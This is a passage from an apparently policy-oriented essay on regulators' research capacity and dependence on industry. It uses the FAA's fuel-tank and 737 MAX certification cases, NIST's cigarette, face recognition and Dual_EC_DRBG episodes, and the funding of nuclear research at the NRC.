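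The airlines' association and Airbus wanted the FAA to withdraw the proposal. Their case depended on how many explosions the agency's other measures would prevent. The FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) estimated that four American airliners would explode over 35 years if nothing changed, and that the agency's new measures against sparks would prevent half of them, leaving two for inerting to prevent. If the measures against sparks were 90% effective, as the airlines' association thought, only 0.4 would be left, and inerting would be worth a fifth as much.

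Laboratory tests of vapor could not settle this, but the FAA had other evidence. After the companies finished their safety reviews, inspectors found ignition sources that the reviews had missed, including a loose screw that could fall into the windings of an A320 fuel pump. In 2006 a wing tank of a Boeing 727 exploded on the ground in India after a modification intended to make it safer. Sandia National Laboratories also considered the 50% estimate reasonable. The FAA accepted some of the industry's other criticisms and lowered its estimate of past accidents from one per 60 million flight hours to one per 100 million, the figure Boeing had suggested.

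Even with the cheaper system, the FAA put the chance that the rule's measurable benefits would exceed its costs at only 23%, according to GAO. The agency justified the rule partly by harms that such estimates leave out, such as public fear after a midair explosion. The Flight Safety Foundation reported the cost of the 2005 proposal as $808 million over 49 years. This is far below the 2001 working group's estimate of billions, although the two figures cover different periods and probably different fleets.

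The researchers had outside help in making the case for inerting. The NTSB had had it on its list of most wanted safety improvements since 2002, and AviationPros' *NTSB Chairman Commends FAA on Major Advancement In Aviation Safety* quotes the board's view that the rule resulted from its recommendation. Victims' families also pressed for action, and a Thai Airways 737 exploded on the ground in Bangkok in 2001. But political pressure was not enough without a practical fix. The NTSB had first recommended making fuel tanks less flammable in 1996, and two working groups had still advised against inerting existing aircraft.

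The laboratory also had a partner in the certification office. The A320 report gives its sponsor's code as ANM-112, the engineering branch near Seattle that handled the rule. Mike Dostert, an engineer there, was the FAA's technical contact for both the proposed and final rules. The laboratory's distance from that office mattered less because someone working on the rule wanted the results.

### How Boeing came to certify Boeing's aircraft

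The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), a review of the FAA's aircraft certification process, counts 4,173 approvals of modifications and 10,340 approvals of replacement parts in the five years to 2017. For decades the FAA therefore appointed individual company engineers to certify particular items on its behalf, and its own engineers supervised them directly.

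In the 2000s the FAA moved to a system called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). A company with this status runs its own certification unit and manages the people in it, while the FAA mainly supervises the unit's procedures. Members of the largest unit, Boeing's, represent the FAA but stay on Boeing's payroll, unlike the outside auditors proposed for AI companies.

Delegation makes sense when the company's engineers know more than the FAA's and the question has a settled answer. A delegated engineer can confirm that a seat passed the burner test, because the FAA has already decided what counts as passing. Delegation is riskier when the hard part is deciding what could go wrong.

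### The software on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. In some steep maneuvers the engines tend to push the nose up. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal surface on the tail.

Engineers rate each possible failure by its worst likely effect, and the rating determines how rare the failure must be. Under FAA guidance, a "major" failure may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one about once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one about once in a billion. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would recognize and correct the problem within about four seconds. That rating allowed MCAS to rely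 on one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

In 2016, after test flights, Boeing changed the MCAS software to work at low speeds as well as high ones and to move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees per activation instead of 0.6. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing the change. FAA test pilots knew about it, but important certification engineers and the staff who decided on pilot training told investigators they did not. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS.

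In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft dived into the sea. A similar failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people. The four-second assumption did not account for pilots facing several alarms at once, as these pilots had.

### Two judgments of the same certification

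The Transportation Secretary appointed the special committee in April 2019, and it reported in January 2020. It considered the FAA's certification system effective and did not object to delegation in principle. The experts it consulted agreed that treating the MAX as a new aircraft, rather than a change to an old one, would not have made it safer. The committee recommended that the FAA look more closely at how a changed part affects the rest of the aircraft.

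The committee pointed out that the FAA had at first delegated only 35 of the 93 plans for certifying the MAX to Boeing's unit. But by the inspector general's count, the unit was responsible for 79 of 91 plans by November 2016, and the FAA had also delegated the review of MCAS. The committee also cited a fall in deaths from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal year 2019, the year of both MAX crashes. With about a billion passengers, a rate of 0.6 means about six deaths, so the figure must leave out the 346 people who died in the crashes, which were both on foreign airlines.

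In February 2021 the inspector general reached a much less favorable conclusion. He found that weaknesses in certification and delegation had hindered oversight of the MAX, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS until after the first crash. He also found that only 25 FAA engineers and technical managers oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf.

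The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) adds accounts from seven current and former engineers and managers. Curtis Ewbank, who had worked at Boeing, described a "slice and dice" approach in which reviewers saw parts of the design separately and never properly examined MCAS as a whole. He also thought the FAA lacked the technical knowledge to judge how crews interact with complex automation. Others reported that managers sidelined FAA engineers who raised concerns.

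The committee's Democratic staff wrote the Senate report, which relies on people with grievances. The inspector general's findings carry more weight because his auditors examined records and interviewed both sides. The special committee described its approach as collaborative and did not try to assign blame, so it was more likely to learn how the system should work than how it failed. Delegation may still be a reasonable way to certify most parts of an aircraft. The evidence against it is strongest for new software whose safety depended on untested assumptions about people.

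### What changed after the crashes

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, kept delegation but limited it. The FAA may not delegate the certification of a safety-critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. It must approve each member of a company's certification unit and assign its own safety advisers to them. The law also ordered a review of whether the FAA had enough technical staff, but by late 2021 the agency had missed the deadline. The law extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees as well. Dostert, the engineer from the fuel-tank rule, was among the whistleblowers who helped shape the law.

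In February 2024 an expert panel created by the law reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and its other employees over safety. A month earlier, a plug covering an unused door opening had blown off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing workers had not replaced four bolts. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and oversight, and found that the FAA's ineffective enforcement had contributed. The FAA limited 737 MAX production and sent more inspectors to the factories. In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing issue some final safety certificates for new aircraft again, a power it had withdrawn after the crashes and later quality problems.

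### Could the laboratory have caught it?

The Technical Center was poorly prepared to provide the expertise on MCAS that the FAA lacked. Its human factors laboratory concentrated on air traffic controllers, and other FAA researchers studied pilots. The necessary experiment was not difficult, however. Researchers could have put ordinary airline crews in a simulator, triggered MCAS and the alarms that a failed sensor would set off without warning them, and timed their reactions. According to House investigators, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulation and judged the result catastrophic.

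Such an experiment would have checked Boeing's assumption, as the cladding tests checked the reactor makers' temperature limits. Nobody at the FAA had reason to order it, because Boeing's own engineers were certifying the system and the FAA's certification engineers had not understood how much it had changed. But in the fuel-tank case, an accident had already revealed the danger, and an FAA engineer was waiting for the researchers' answer.

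Managers can still overrule experts who have a place in the decision. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the Senate committee that before the FAA certified the Boeing 787, a colleague warned managers that its lithium-ion battery needed a fireproof enclosure. The FAA approved the aircraft without one. After battery fires grounded the 787 in 2013, the fix included a steel box vented to the outside, which Collins says his colleague had originally proposed. This is one former employee's account, but it suggests that a laboratory closer to the certification office would have helped with the MAX only if managers had been willing to delay the aircraft until the laboratory had results.

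## Measuring without power to enforce: NIST

The FAA could write its researchers' fire tests into rules that airlines had to obey, but NIST can only publish a test and rely on others with more power to use it. Regulators, state governments, courts, buyers and private standards groups often use NIST's tests, because good tests are hard to design and few of these groups have the staff to do it. NIST's influence therefore depends on whether they trust its measurements.

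### What measurement science involves

*Measurement science* is the work of turning a vague property into a number that different people can obtain independently. Researchers must first define what they are measuring, because words like "safe" and "accurate" are not quantities. They then write a procedure so specific that separate laboratories get nearly the same result, and calculate how much the results still vary.

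A test is *reliable* if it gives the same result every time. It is *valid* only if the result also helps predict something people care about, such as whether a house will burn down. NIST can check reliability in its own laboratories and a few others, but validity often becomes clear only after people have used the test for years.

### Cigarettes that go out by themselves

Cigarettes dropped on furniture have long been a leading cause of fatal home fires in the United States. The first attempt to regulate cigarettes as a fire hazard came in 1974, according to *Impact of reduced ignition propensity cigarette regulation on consumer smoking behavior*. In 1984 Congress passed the Cigarette Safety Act, which set up a study group that included tobacco companies, furniture makers and health organizations. The group concluded in 1987 that cigarettes less likely to start fires were technically feasible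 and might be commercially feasible.

But a regulator couldn't require such cigarettes without a way to recognize them. Under the Fire Safe Cigarette Act of 1990, NIST developed two tests, which Gann and Guthrie (2003) describe in *Robustness of Measuring the Ignition Strength of Cigarettes with ASTM Method E2187-02b*. In one, a technician places a lit cigarette on a small imitation of a chair, made of cotton fabric over foam, and records whether the chair begins to smolder. In the other, the cigarette lies on layers of filter paper, which draw off heat without catching fire, and the technician records whether it burns to the end. The share of cigarettes that do is the measure of *ignition strength*.

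The filter paper test is further removed from a real fire than the imitation furniture test, so the researchers compared the two. The results matched closely for two of the three thicknesses of paper, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the thickest paper, the correlation was only 0.55. The paper test became the standard partly because manufacturers had stopped making the fabrics that the furniture test needed.

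In 1993 nine laboratories, five of them run by the cigarette industry, tried both tests. Some disagreement was inevitable, because even identical cigarettes don't all behave alike. If a cigarette burns its full length with probability *p* and a laboratory tests *n* of them, chance alone will keep 95% of the differences between two such tests within about

2.8 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

If a cigarette burns fully 20% of the time and a test uses 40 cigarettes, the limit is 18 percentage points. Gann and Guthrie give the same figure for repeat tests in one laboratory and 21 points for tests in different laboratories. Changing laboratories therefore added little variation, so tobacco companies could not easily claim that the result depended on who did the test.

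In 2000 New York passed a law requiring cigarettes to be "substantially less likely" to start a fire, and state officials needed a test to define the phrase, according to NIST. NIST worked with them to refine the filter paper method. ASTM International, a private organization that publishes technical standards, adopted the method in 2002.

Some results from a private laboratory hired by New York differed from NIST's by more than expected. ASTM's draft had mistakenly given the thickness of a metal rim in the apparatus as 3 millimeters instead of 6.2, and some of the filter paper was unusually light. In a check at NIST, one kind of cigarette burned completely in 71% of tests with the correct rim and normal paper, 46% with the thin rim, and 79% with the light paper. Each figure came from only 24 cigarettes, so chance explains some of the difference. ASTM corrected the rim and tightened the specification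 for the paper.

Tobacco companies resisted the standard but also helped to write it. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), NIST's Richard Gann spent more than ten years persuading manufacturers to cooperate, and cigarette companies on the ASTM committee then helped to develop the method. The industry argued that smokers would reject the new cigarettes and that their smoke might be more toxic. Philip Morris had meanwhile test-marketed a version of its Merit brand with bands of less porous paper, which reduce the air reaching the burning tip. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, asked NIST to test the banded cigarette, and NIST agreed, although it does not routinely test products.

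New York's rule, which took effect on June 28, 2004, allowed no more than 25% of a brand's cigarettes to burn their full length in the test. In *Effect of the New York State cigarette fire safety standard*, Connolly, Alpert and colleagues compared the industry's objections with what happened after the rule took effect. Brands sold in New York burned fully about 10% of the time, compared with almost 100% for the same brands in other states. Sales did not suffer, and the smoke contained similar levels of most toxic substances. Every other state eventually adopted the same standard, and Canada and Australia introduced similar rules.

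The effect on fires is much less certain. Harvard researchers estimated that the Massachusetts law had reduced the likelihood of accidental home fires caused by cigarettes by 28%, according to Medical Xpress' *Massachusetts' fire-safe cigarette law appears to decrease likelihood of residential fires* (2014). Yau and Marshall (2014), in *Association between fire-safe cigarette legislation and residential fire deaths*, found that state laws were associated with a 19% fall in all residential fire deaths. That seems too large. Smoking causes about that share of these deaths, so the laws would have had to prevent nearly all of them, even though some legal cigarettes still burn to the end.

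In *Are fire safe cigarettes actually fire safe?*, Bonander, Jakobsson and Nilson (2017) used a stricter method, comparing changes in states that had adopted the laws with changes in states that had not yet done so, and allowing for each state's existing trend. They found no statistically significant effect on fire deaths or on the rate of fires caused by cigarettes. Bonander called the evidence for the laws "rather weak" in Lincoln Daily News' *Effectiveness of fire-safe cigarette laws still unclear*. Fire deaths were already falling for other reasons, and a study that ignores this will overstate the laws' effect. But a modest benefit would be hard to detect in state data, so the 2017 result does not prove that the laws failed.

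*Fire safety of fire safe cigarettes*, a review by the Dutch government institute NIPV, points to two limits of the standard. It allows a quarter of the cigarettes to fail the test, and it covers only factory-made cigarettes sold legally. NIST's test made regulation possible and withstood scrutiny from the industry it affected, but it could not ensure that cigarettes that go out on filter paper would also prevent deaths from sofa fires.

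### Testing face recognition software

NIST's closest parallel to testing AI models is its evaluation of face recognition software, which began in the 1990s. Verification software checks whether two photographs show the same person, as a passport gate does. Identification software searches a large collection of photographs, called a gallery, for one person. The police might use it to look for a suspect among millions of mugshots.

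Developers give NIST their software, and NIST's staff run it on photographs that the developers have never seen, which NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2006* calls "sequestered data". If developers had these photographs, they could train their software on them, and a high score might not show how well it works on new ones. Government agencies supply many of the photographs from mugshots, visa applications and border crossings. NIST therefore doesn't depend on the companies for its test data, unlike the FAA's advisers, who depended on airlines and manufacturers for cost figures on inerting fuel tanks.

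The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the user chooses a threshold above which a pair counts as a match. NIST measures two kinds of error:

- The *false match rate* is the share of pairs showing different people that score at or above the threshold.
- The *false non-match rate* is the share of pairs showing the same person that score below it.

Raising the match threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so a claim that software is "99% accurate" means little by itself. NIST sets all verification programs to the same low false match rate, such as one in a million, and compares how often each one fails to recognize the right person.

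Large searches need an even stricter threshold. If every comparison had a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a search through 12 million people would produce 12 false matches on average. An error rate that is excellent for unlocking a phone could therefore lead police to a dozen innocent people.

The tests run continuously, and NIST lets developers submit new software to most of them every four months. The wait also helps keep the scores meaningful, because a company can learn a little about the hidden photographs from each score. If it could submit every day, it might learn to do well on the test without getting better at recognizing faces.

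NIST publishes face recognition test results under each developer's name, as it did for eight new algorithms in *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, a 2021 update by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka. The verification test had 560 entries by February 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Accura Scan reports strong face biometric accuracy results across NIST categories*. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that Entrust's software rose from 289th to 178th in one category in January 2026.

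Companies use the rankings in their advertising. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced "top performance" in the identification test. The company reported first place in every mugshot category, including a gallery of 12 million people, and over 40% fewer errors on visa photographs than its 2025 entry, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026). Buyers get a comparison they could not easily make themselves, and companies have a reason to reduce errors even though no rule requires it.

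NIST has also published results that embarrassed the industry. In December 2019 it reported how error rates differed between demographic groups, after testing 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. False matches were also more common for women than for men. Among algorithms developed in the United States, false match rates were highest for American Indians.

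The differences were avoidable. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces. This suggests that training data matters, although the researchers did not test that explanation. In identification, some of the most accurate algorithms had no detectable difference in false matches between groups. A buyer who read the report could choose better software, and a company could no longer credibly say that the problem was unsolvable.

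NIST could not require anyone to fix the problem, or even to take part in its tests. Amazon, which had marketed its face recognition software to the police, had not submitted it for testing. NIST also tests only the software, so its results cannot show whether a police officer will treat a possible match as proof of guilt.

### The battery additive and the director's dismissal

Before 1988, when NIST was called the National Bureau of Standards, it usually avoided publishing test results for named brands. *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history, describes one reason for this caution. In 1942 the Bureau tested a waterproof paint called Aquella on four walls and rated two of them "excellent". By the time New York City's building board published the report on this test and approved the paint, the Bureau had retested the walls and rated none better than "good".

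The Bureau had been testing additives for car batteries since 1919 and had never found one that helped. It published general warnings without naming products. In the late 1940s a California businessman, Jess Ritchie, began selling an additive called AD-X2, a mixture of sodium and magnesium sulfates. He insisted it was different from the others, and he had many satisfied customers and the support of a respected chemist he employed as a consultant.

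The Bureau compared treated batteries with similar untreated ones and found no benefit. Its scientists thought the customers were probably noticing the effect of the instructions, which told them to clean the battery, top it up and charge it slowly. By early 1952, 29 members of Congress had contacted the Bureau about AD-X2, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024). In May the director, Allen Astin, supervised another test, using a procedure that Ritchie said would prove his product's worth. That test also found no effect.

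In February 1953 the Post Office barred Ritchie's company from using the mail, citing fraud. Three days later it suspended the order at the request of Sinclair Weeks, the new Secretary of Commerce, whose department included the Bureau. In March Weeks's deputy told Astin to resign. Weeks told a Senate committee that the Bureau was not objective enough because it ignored "the play of the market place".

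Weeks's more serious argument was that the Bureau's findings could keep a new product off the market, even though it was not supposed to approve or condemn products, and that a small company had little chance against the government. Senator Homer Ferguson pressed Astin on the same point that June. Astin replied that the Bureau was "a fact finding organization" and that other agencies did the regulating. Astin was right about the law, but a damaging report can have much the same effect as a ban, as Ferguson argued.

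Scientists protested at once, and as many as 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to resign. The president of the National Academy of Sciences refused to organize a review of the battery tests unless Astin stayed at least temporarily. Weeks agreed to this in April and formally reinstated Astin in August. The Academy's committee reported in October that the Bureau's work on batteries was "excellent" and that AD-X2 was "without merit".

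The Bureau had studied batteries since 1917, and its specialists could defend their methods before outside experts. But the science alone did not save Astin. Martin (2025), a historian of science, argues that scientists won because they organized politically and because Astin impressed even hostile senators as an honest civil servant. He never convinced many of them about the additive. They could not believe that so many businessmen had bought a useless product, and they thought tests in ordinary vehicles would be more realistic than laboratory tests. Astin answered that laboratory tests were more informative because it was much harder in the field to hold everything constant except the additive.

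Ritchie also benefited from the affair. The Post Office canceled its fraud order, and in 1956 the FTC dismissed its complaint against his advertising after a hearing examiner decided that the customers' testimony balanced the scientific evidence. The Bureau's measurements were correct, but the agencies with the power to act did not follow its findings.

Astin told the Senate that letting a business group publish statements naming AD-X2 was a "deviation from the usual practice". The Bureau said it had made the exception because Ritchie's supporters claimed that its general warnings did not apply to his product. The official history is therefore too generous in saying that the Bureau did everything in accordance with its policy.

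The Bureau later stopped testing commercial products. This reduced the risk of similar disputes, but the public lost an independent source of information. NIST now judges companies' products by name again in its face recognition tests, but with less risk. Companies choose to enter, all take the same test, and NIST ranks the software without approving it. A company that does badly can try again in four months, whereas Ritchie faced the loss of his business.

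### A random number generator with a possible back door

The National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, survived the AD-X2 affair partly because its scientists understood batteries. About 50 years later, NIST approved an encryption method that none of its staff had the expertise to judge.

Encryption depends on secret keys, which computers make from numbers that nobody else can predict. A *random bit generator* starts with a small amount of secret data and expands it into a long series of numbers that look random. Anyone who can predict the series can work out the keys and read the messages.

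One such generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and also intercepts foreign ones. The generator uses points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object with its own form of addition. Adding a point to itself *d* times is easy, even when *d* is enormous, but working out *d* from the result is practically impossible.

The generator uses two published points, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number, *s*, that changes at every step. In simplified form, the generator does two things at each step:

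- It calculates *sQ* and outputs most of the digits of that point's first coordinate.
- It calculates *sP* and uses that point's first coordinate as the next secret number.

If whoever chose the points first picked a secret number *d* and set *P* = *dQ*, that person could take the output, recover the point *sQ* and multiply it by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*.

This gives the next secret number and therefore all of the generator's later output. The generator withholds only 16 bits of each output, so a computer can quickly try all of the roughly 65,000 possibilities. Nobody else can find *d* by examining *P* and *Q*, so only the person who made these constants can tell that they are compromised.

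NIST and the NSA worked on the generator in X9, a standards committee for the financial industry, while NIST prepared its own standard from the same material. In 2005 researchers pointed out that the constants could hide a back door. In 2006 others showed that the output was slightly biased, which should have been enough to disqualify the generator. Discarding more of the output would have removed the bias and made any back door impractical to use. The NSA argued that this was unnecessary, and NIST accepted its view.

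NIST published the standard in 2006 with the NSA's constants. It added a method for generating alternatives but required companies seeking NIST certification to include the originals. More than 50 certified products contained the generator, and some versions of a widely used software library from the company RSA used it by default.

In September 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA program to weaken commercial encryption. NIST advised people to stop using the generator within days and removed it from the standard in 2015. Nobody has published the secret number *d* for the NSA's constants, so the evidence for a back door remains circumstantial. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who reviewed the case for NIST, thought a back door was "highly likely".

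NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology published assessments by seven outside experts, including Felten, in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). Felten found that NIST then had no specialist in elliptic curves, and that its staff were short of time and deferred to the NSA. The staff admitted that they had asked whether they believed the generator had a back door, when they should have asked whether to include a generator that could have one.

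The danger was the same as in information capture, although the NSA is a government agency, not an industry. The law also required NIST to consult the NSA, whose advice had sometimes been excellent. In the 1970s the NSA made unexplained changes to the Data Encryption Standard, and outsiders suspected sabotage. Cryptographers later learned that some of the changes protected the standard against an attack not yet publicly known. But the NSA had also supported a shorter key, which made the standard easier to break. Without its own experts, NIST could not tell the good advice from the bad, as Cohen and Levinthal would have predicted.

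The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. The committee also encouraged open competitions, such as the one that produced the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001. Competing teams publicly looked for weaknesses in each other's designs, so NIST did not have to rely on one powerful adviser or match the NSA's expertise by itself.

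Kelsey (2015), a NIST cryptographer, listed the agency's reforms in the presentation *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*. NIST would keep better records, publish and answer public comments, and name NSA staff as authors when they helped write a standard. Kelsey doubted that these procedures would be enough to prevent a repeat. He had more confidence in independent expertise and a change in NIST's culture.

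NIST helped its recovery by being open about the failure. The reviewers praised its staff for handing over documents and explaining their mistakes, and Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, thought the staff had probably been too hard on themselves. According to Felten, cryptographers generally believed that NIST had not wanted a back door and had not knowingly allowed one, but he still expected the agency to need time to regain their trust.

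## Fees, shared data and staff: the routes to dependence on industry

NIST approved a suspect random number generator because it relied on another agency's experts. A regulator's research arm can come to rely on industry in much the same way. Companies may pay for its experiments, run some of them jointly with it, own the materials needed for others, and later hire its scientists.

The NRC's commissioners heard competing views on several of these problems at a public meeting on May 10, 2001, transcribed in *Briefing on Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research (RES) Programs and Performance* (NRC, 2001). A panel of 17 people from industry, universities, government and public interest groups had been examining the research office since the previous summer, under Kenneth Rogers, a former commissioner. The members did not try to reach a consensus. *Role and Direction of Nuclear Regulatory Research*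 (Durante and Johnson, 2001) compiles their separate submissions and lists the conclusions they shared. Johnson worked for the NRC, so that list is partly the agency's own interpretation of its critics' views.

### Fees and the fall in nuclear research

Reactor owners can't use their fees to buy a favorable result from the NRC, because the fees are compulsory and no company pays for a particular study. But they can complain to Congress about the total bill, and research is easy to cut because no applicant is waiting for it. Research spending did fall a long way. The National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development* gives the first three figures in the table. Commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield mentioned the fourth at the 2001 meeting, and the last comes from the NCSES survey. The right-hand column adjusts the figures for consumer prices.

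| Fiscal year | NRC research spending | In 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $52 million | about $300 million |
| 1981 | $209 million | about $720 million |
| 1986 (planned) | $108 million | about $310 million |
| 2001 | about $40 million | about $70 million |
| 2024 | $73 million | $73 million |

These figures may not all measure the same thing, but that is unlikely to explain a fall of about 90% between 1981 and 2001.

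Harold Ray, an executive at the utility Southern California Edison, told the commissioners that he generally deplored the decline and that it was a direct result of relying on fees. Regulated companies rarely ask their regulator to do more research. But Ray wanted somebody else to pay for much of it, which may have influenced his view of the cause.

The dates support him only in part. Congress made licensees pay up to a third of the NRC's budget from 1986 and nearly all of it from 1991. But research spending had already fallen by more than half in real terms by 1986, nearly two-thirds of its total decline to 2001. The National Academies attribute that earlier drop to cuts in congressional appropriations. Much of it came from closing LOFT, the test reactor in Idaho. Contracts with the Idaho laboratory fell from about $82 million in 1981 (39% of the program) to less than $20 million in 1986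 (less than 18%), which accounts for about 60% of the money lost.

Fees could explain more of the next decline, when spending fell by another three-quarters in real terms between 1986 and 2001. Commissioner Edward McGaffigan gave the meeting a different reason, saying that Congress would not trust the agency with more money until it had handled license transfers and renewals well, so that immediate work came first. The two explanations are compatible, because utilities that resented their fees and wanted faster decisions were talking to the same members of Congress.

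From 2001, Congress gradually raised the share of the NRC's budget that taxpayers pay, and research spending in 2024 was about the same in real terms as in 2001. That is consistent with Ray's account, but taxpayers' money hasn't made research secure. The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed FY 2027 DOE, NRC budgets ask for less* reports that the NRC asked for about 8% less overall for 2027 and reduced its request for the reactor safety program by a similar share, partly by cutting reactor research.

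#### What the money left out

The panel worried more about research the NRC wasn't doing than about bias in its studies. It concluded that the office was underfunded by $4 million to $12 million a year, or 10% to 30% of its budget, and that anticipatory research suffered most. The office ranked projects by how much they would advance the agency's goals, which included reducing unnecessary burdens on companies. Under this method, Rogers said, anticipatory research "just automatically always came down at the bottom."

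The estimate of the shortfall came from the research office's own list of unfunded projects, and an office has an incentive to make such a list long. Merrifield compared it to the home improvements that he and his wife discuss but can't afford. He then asked Ashok Thadani, the research director, why the projects were not in the budget Thadani had proposed to the Commission. Thadani replied that he had left them out because he did not want his requests to look unrealistic. He had therefore dropped the projects before any commissioner could consider them, and without any company objecting to them.

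Thomas Murley, who had run the NRC's reactor licensing office, said companies would not defend this kind of research because its benefits are diffuse and an executive would find it hard to justify the cost to shareholders. He recommended that the research staff be free to spend about 20% of their budget on exploratory work. While he was at the agency, a Canadian company had talked about seeking approval for its CANDU reactor, whose design American regulators did not know well. Murley could not spare licensing staff for an application that might never come, but he persuaded the research director to start a small study. He said the study saved the agency a lot of time by showing it which questions to ask.

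The panel also wanted Congress to pay for more of the research from general taxation. McGaffigan agreed, pointing out that owners of existing reactors were paying for work on new designs that some of them would never build. But the panel suggested that licensees should pay only for research of "identifiable value" to their own regulation. That would be fairer to the companies but could worsen the bias in topics. A study that might show a safety margin to be too small has obvious value to people living near a reactor, but the reactor's owner may not consider it valuable.

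Little changed at first. The Commission's formal follow-up two weeks later, *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2001), did not mention the shortfall. The Commission asked the staff only where they disagreed with the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards about which lines of research to close. In its *Review and Evaluation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Safety Research Program* (2002), the committee noted some adjustments, including a new study of the risks of running aging reactors at higher power, but thought most of the program had changed too little to justify another full review.

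### Fees for generic drug research

The FDA's experience with generic drugs suggests that fees can also protect research. Since 2012 generic drug makers have paid user fees under an agreement that Congress renews every five years and that commits the FDA to a research program. The agency spends roughly $20 million a year of the fees on outside contracts and grants, and does other studies in its own laboratories. It collects ideas at an annual public workshop and consults the industry about priorities.

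The program mainly produces guidances that tell companies how to show that a copy of a particular drug works like the original. The FDA has published more than 2,000 of them. For an ordinary pill, a company can compare how much of each version reaches the blood. An asthma inhaler needs a different test, which somebody has to develop, because the drug acts in the lungs before it reaches the blood. Generic companies agreed to pay for the research because it helps them get products approved. A reactor owner already has a license and gains much less from research that raises new questions.

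The same arrangement gives the industry a say in the research topics, and companies will suggest work that makes approval easier. Taxpayers and patients also gain from cheaper copies, so this influence falls well short of capture. Independence is harder to maintain when a study could show an approved generic to be inferior, since that would hurt a company that pays the fees. The FDA has acted on such evidence. In 2012, shortly before the fees began, its own trial found that a generic version of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL did not match the original, and the product left the market. Two years later, partly because of its own laboratory tests, the agency stopped rating two generic versions of Concerta, a drug for attention deficit disorder, as interchangeable with the brand. One of the manufacturers, Mallinckrodt, sued.

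These cases show that fee-paying companies could not prevent unwelcome findings, but not how many unwelcome questions the FDA failed to ask. The panel's complaint about the NRC was that it had failed to ask such questions.

### Research shared with the industry

As the NRC's budget shrank, it did more research with partners. In 1997 it signed an agreement with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities fund to do research for them. By 2001 the two were cooperating in six technical areas and were about to add an agreement covering fire. They were more equal partners than they would have been in the mid-1980s. In 1985 EPRI spent about $65 million on nuclear research, only about a third of it on safety, while the NRC planned to spend $108 million the following year, nearly all of it on safety.

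Speakers at the 2001 meeting expressed three views about how far such cooperation should go. Shane Johnson of the Department of Energy said that designers, operators and regulators now understood the technology better, so separate research mattered less than making sure the research was appropriate. He called for "a fundamental change" in how the NRC thought about independence, and said that independent or confirmatory research did not make the best use of the agency's limited money and staff.

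John Gaertner of EPRI did not go as far, but he wanted the NRC to define independence so that it would not unduly restrict joint work or the agency's choice of contractors. He said the national laboratories that did most of the NRC's experiments might not know enough about current plant operations and might have less incentive than others to resolve an issue. Both speakers had something to gain, since the Energy Department promotes nuclear power and EPRI would be the partner in much of the joint research. Gaertner's criticism of the laboratories is still plausible, because a contractor can lose its contract by settling the question it was hired to study.

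Edwin Lyman argued instead that the research office needed to be independent of licensees, the Energy Department and even the rest of the NRC, and that budget cuts had put this independence at risk. Lyman was a physicist at the Nuclear Control Institute, which campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons materials. The institute's president had helped to draft the 1974 law that created the office, and Lyman said its drafters had wanted safety research to be free of the agency that developed reactors.

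The panel tried to satisfy everyone by recommending that the NRC cooperate more while fully keeping its "decisionmaking independence". This protection is weaker than it sounds, because officials may be completely free to decide and still have only the facts that a joint program was designed to collect. A shared experiment is also a weak check on the company's mistakes.

But joint research did not always favor the companies. Dana Powers, speaking for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, singled out the NRC's fuel program for turning a narrow study into an international effort with industry and foreign laboratories, which he praised. The same program later found that cladding could become brittle sooner than the NRC's rule assumed. The fire agreement led in 2005 to a joint method for calculating the risk of a plant fire, and the utilities' trade association then criticized the method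 as too pessimistic. In both cases the partners shared costs and material, but the NRC's side had enough expertise to reach its own conclusions.

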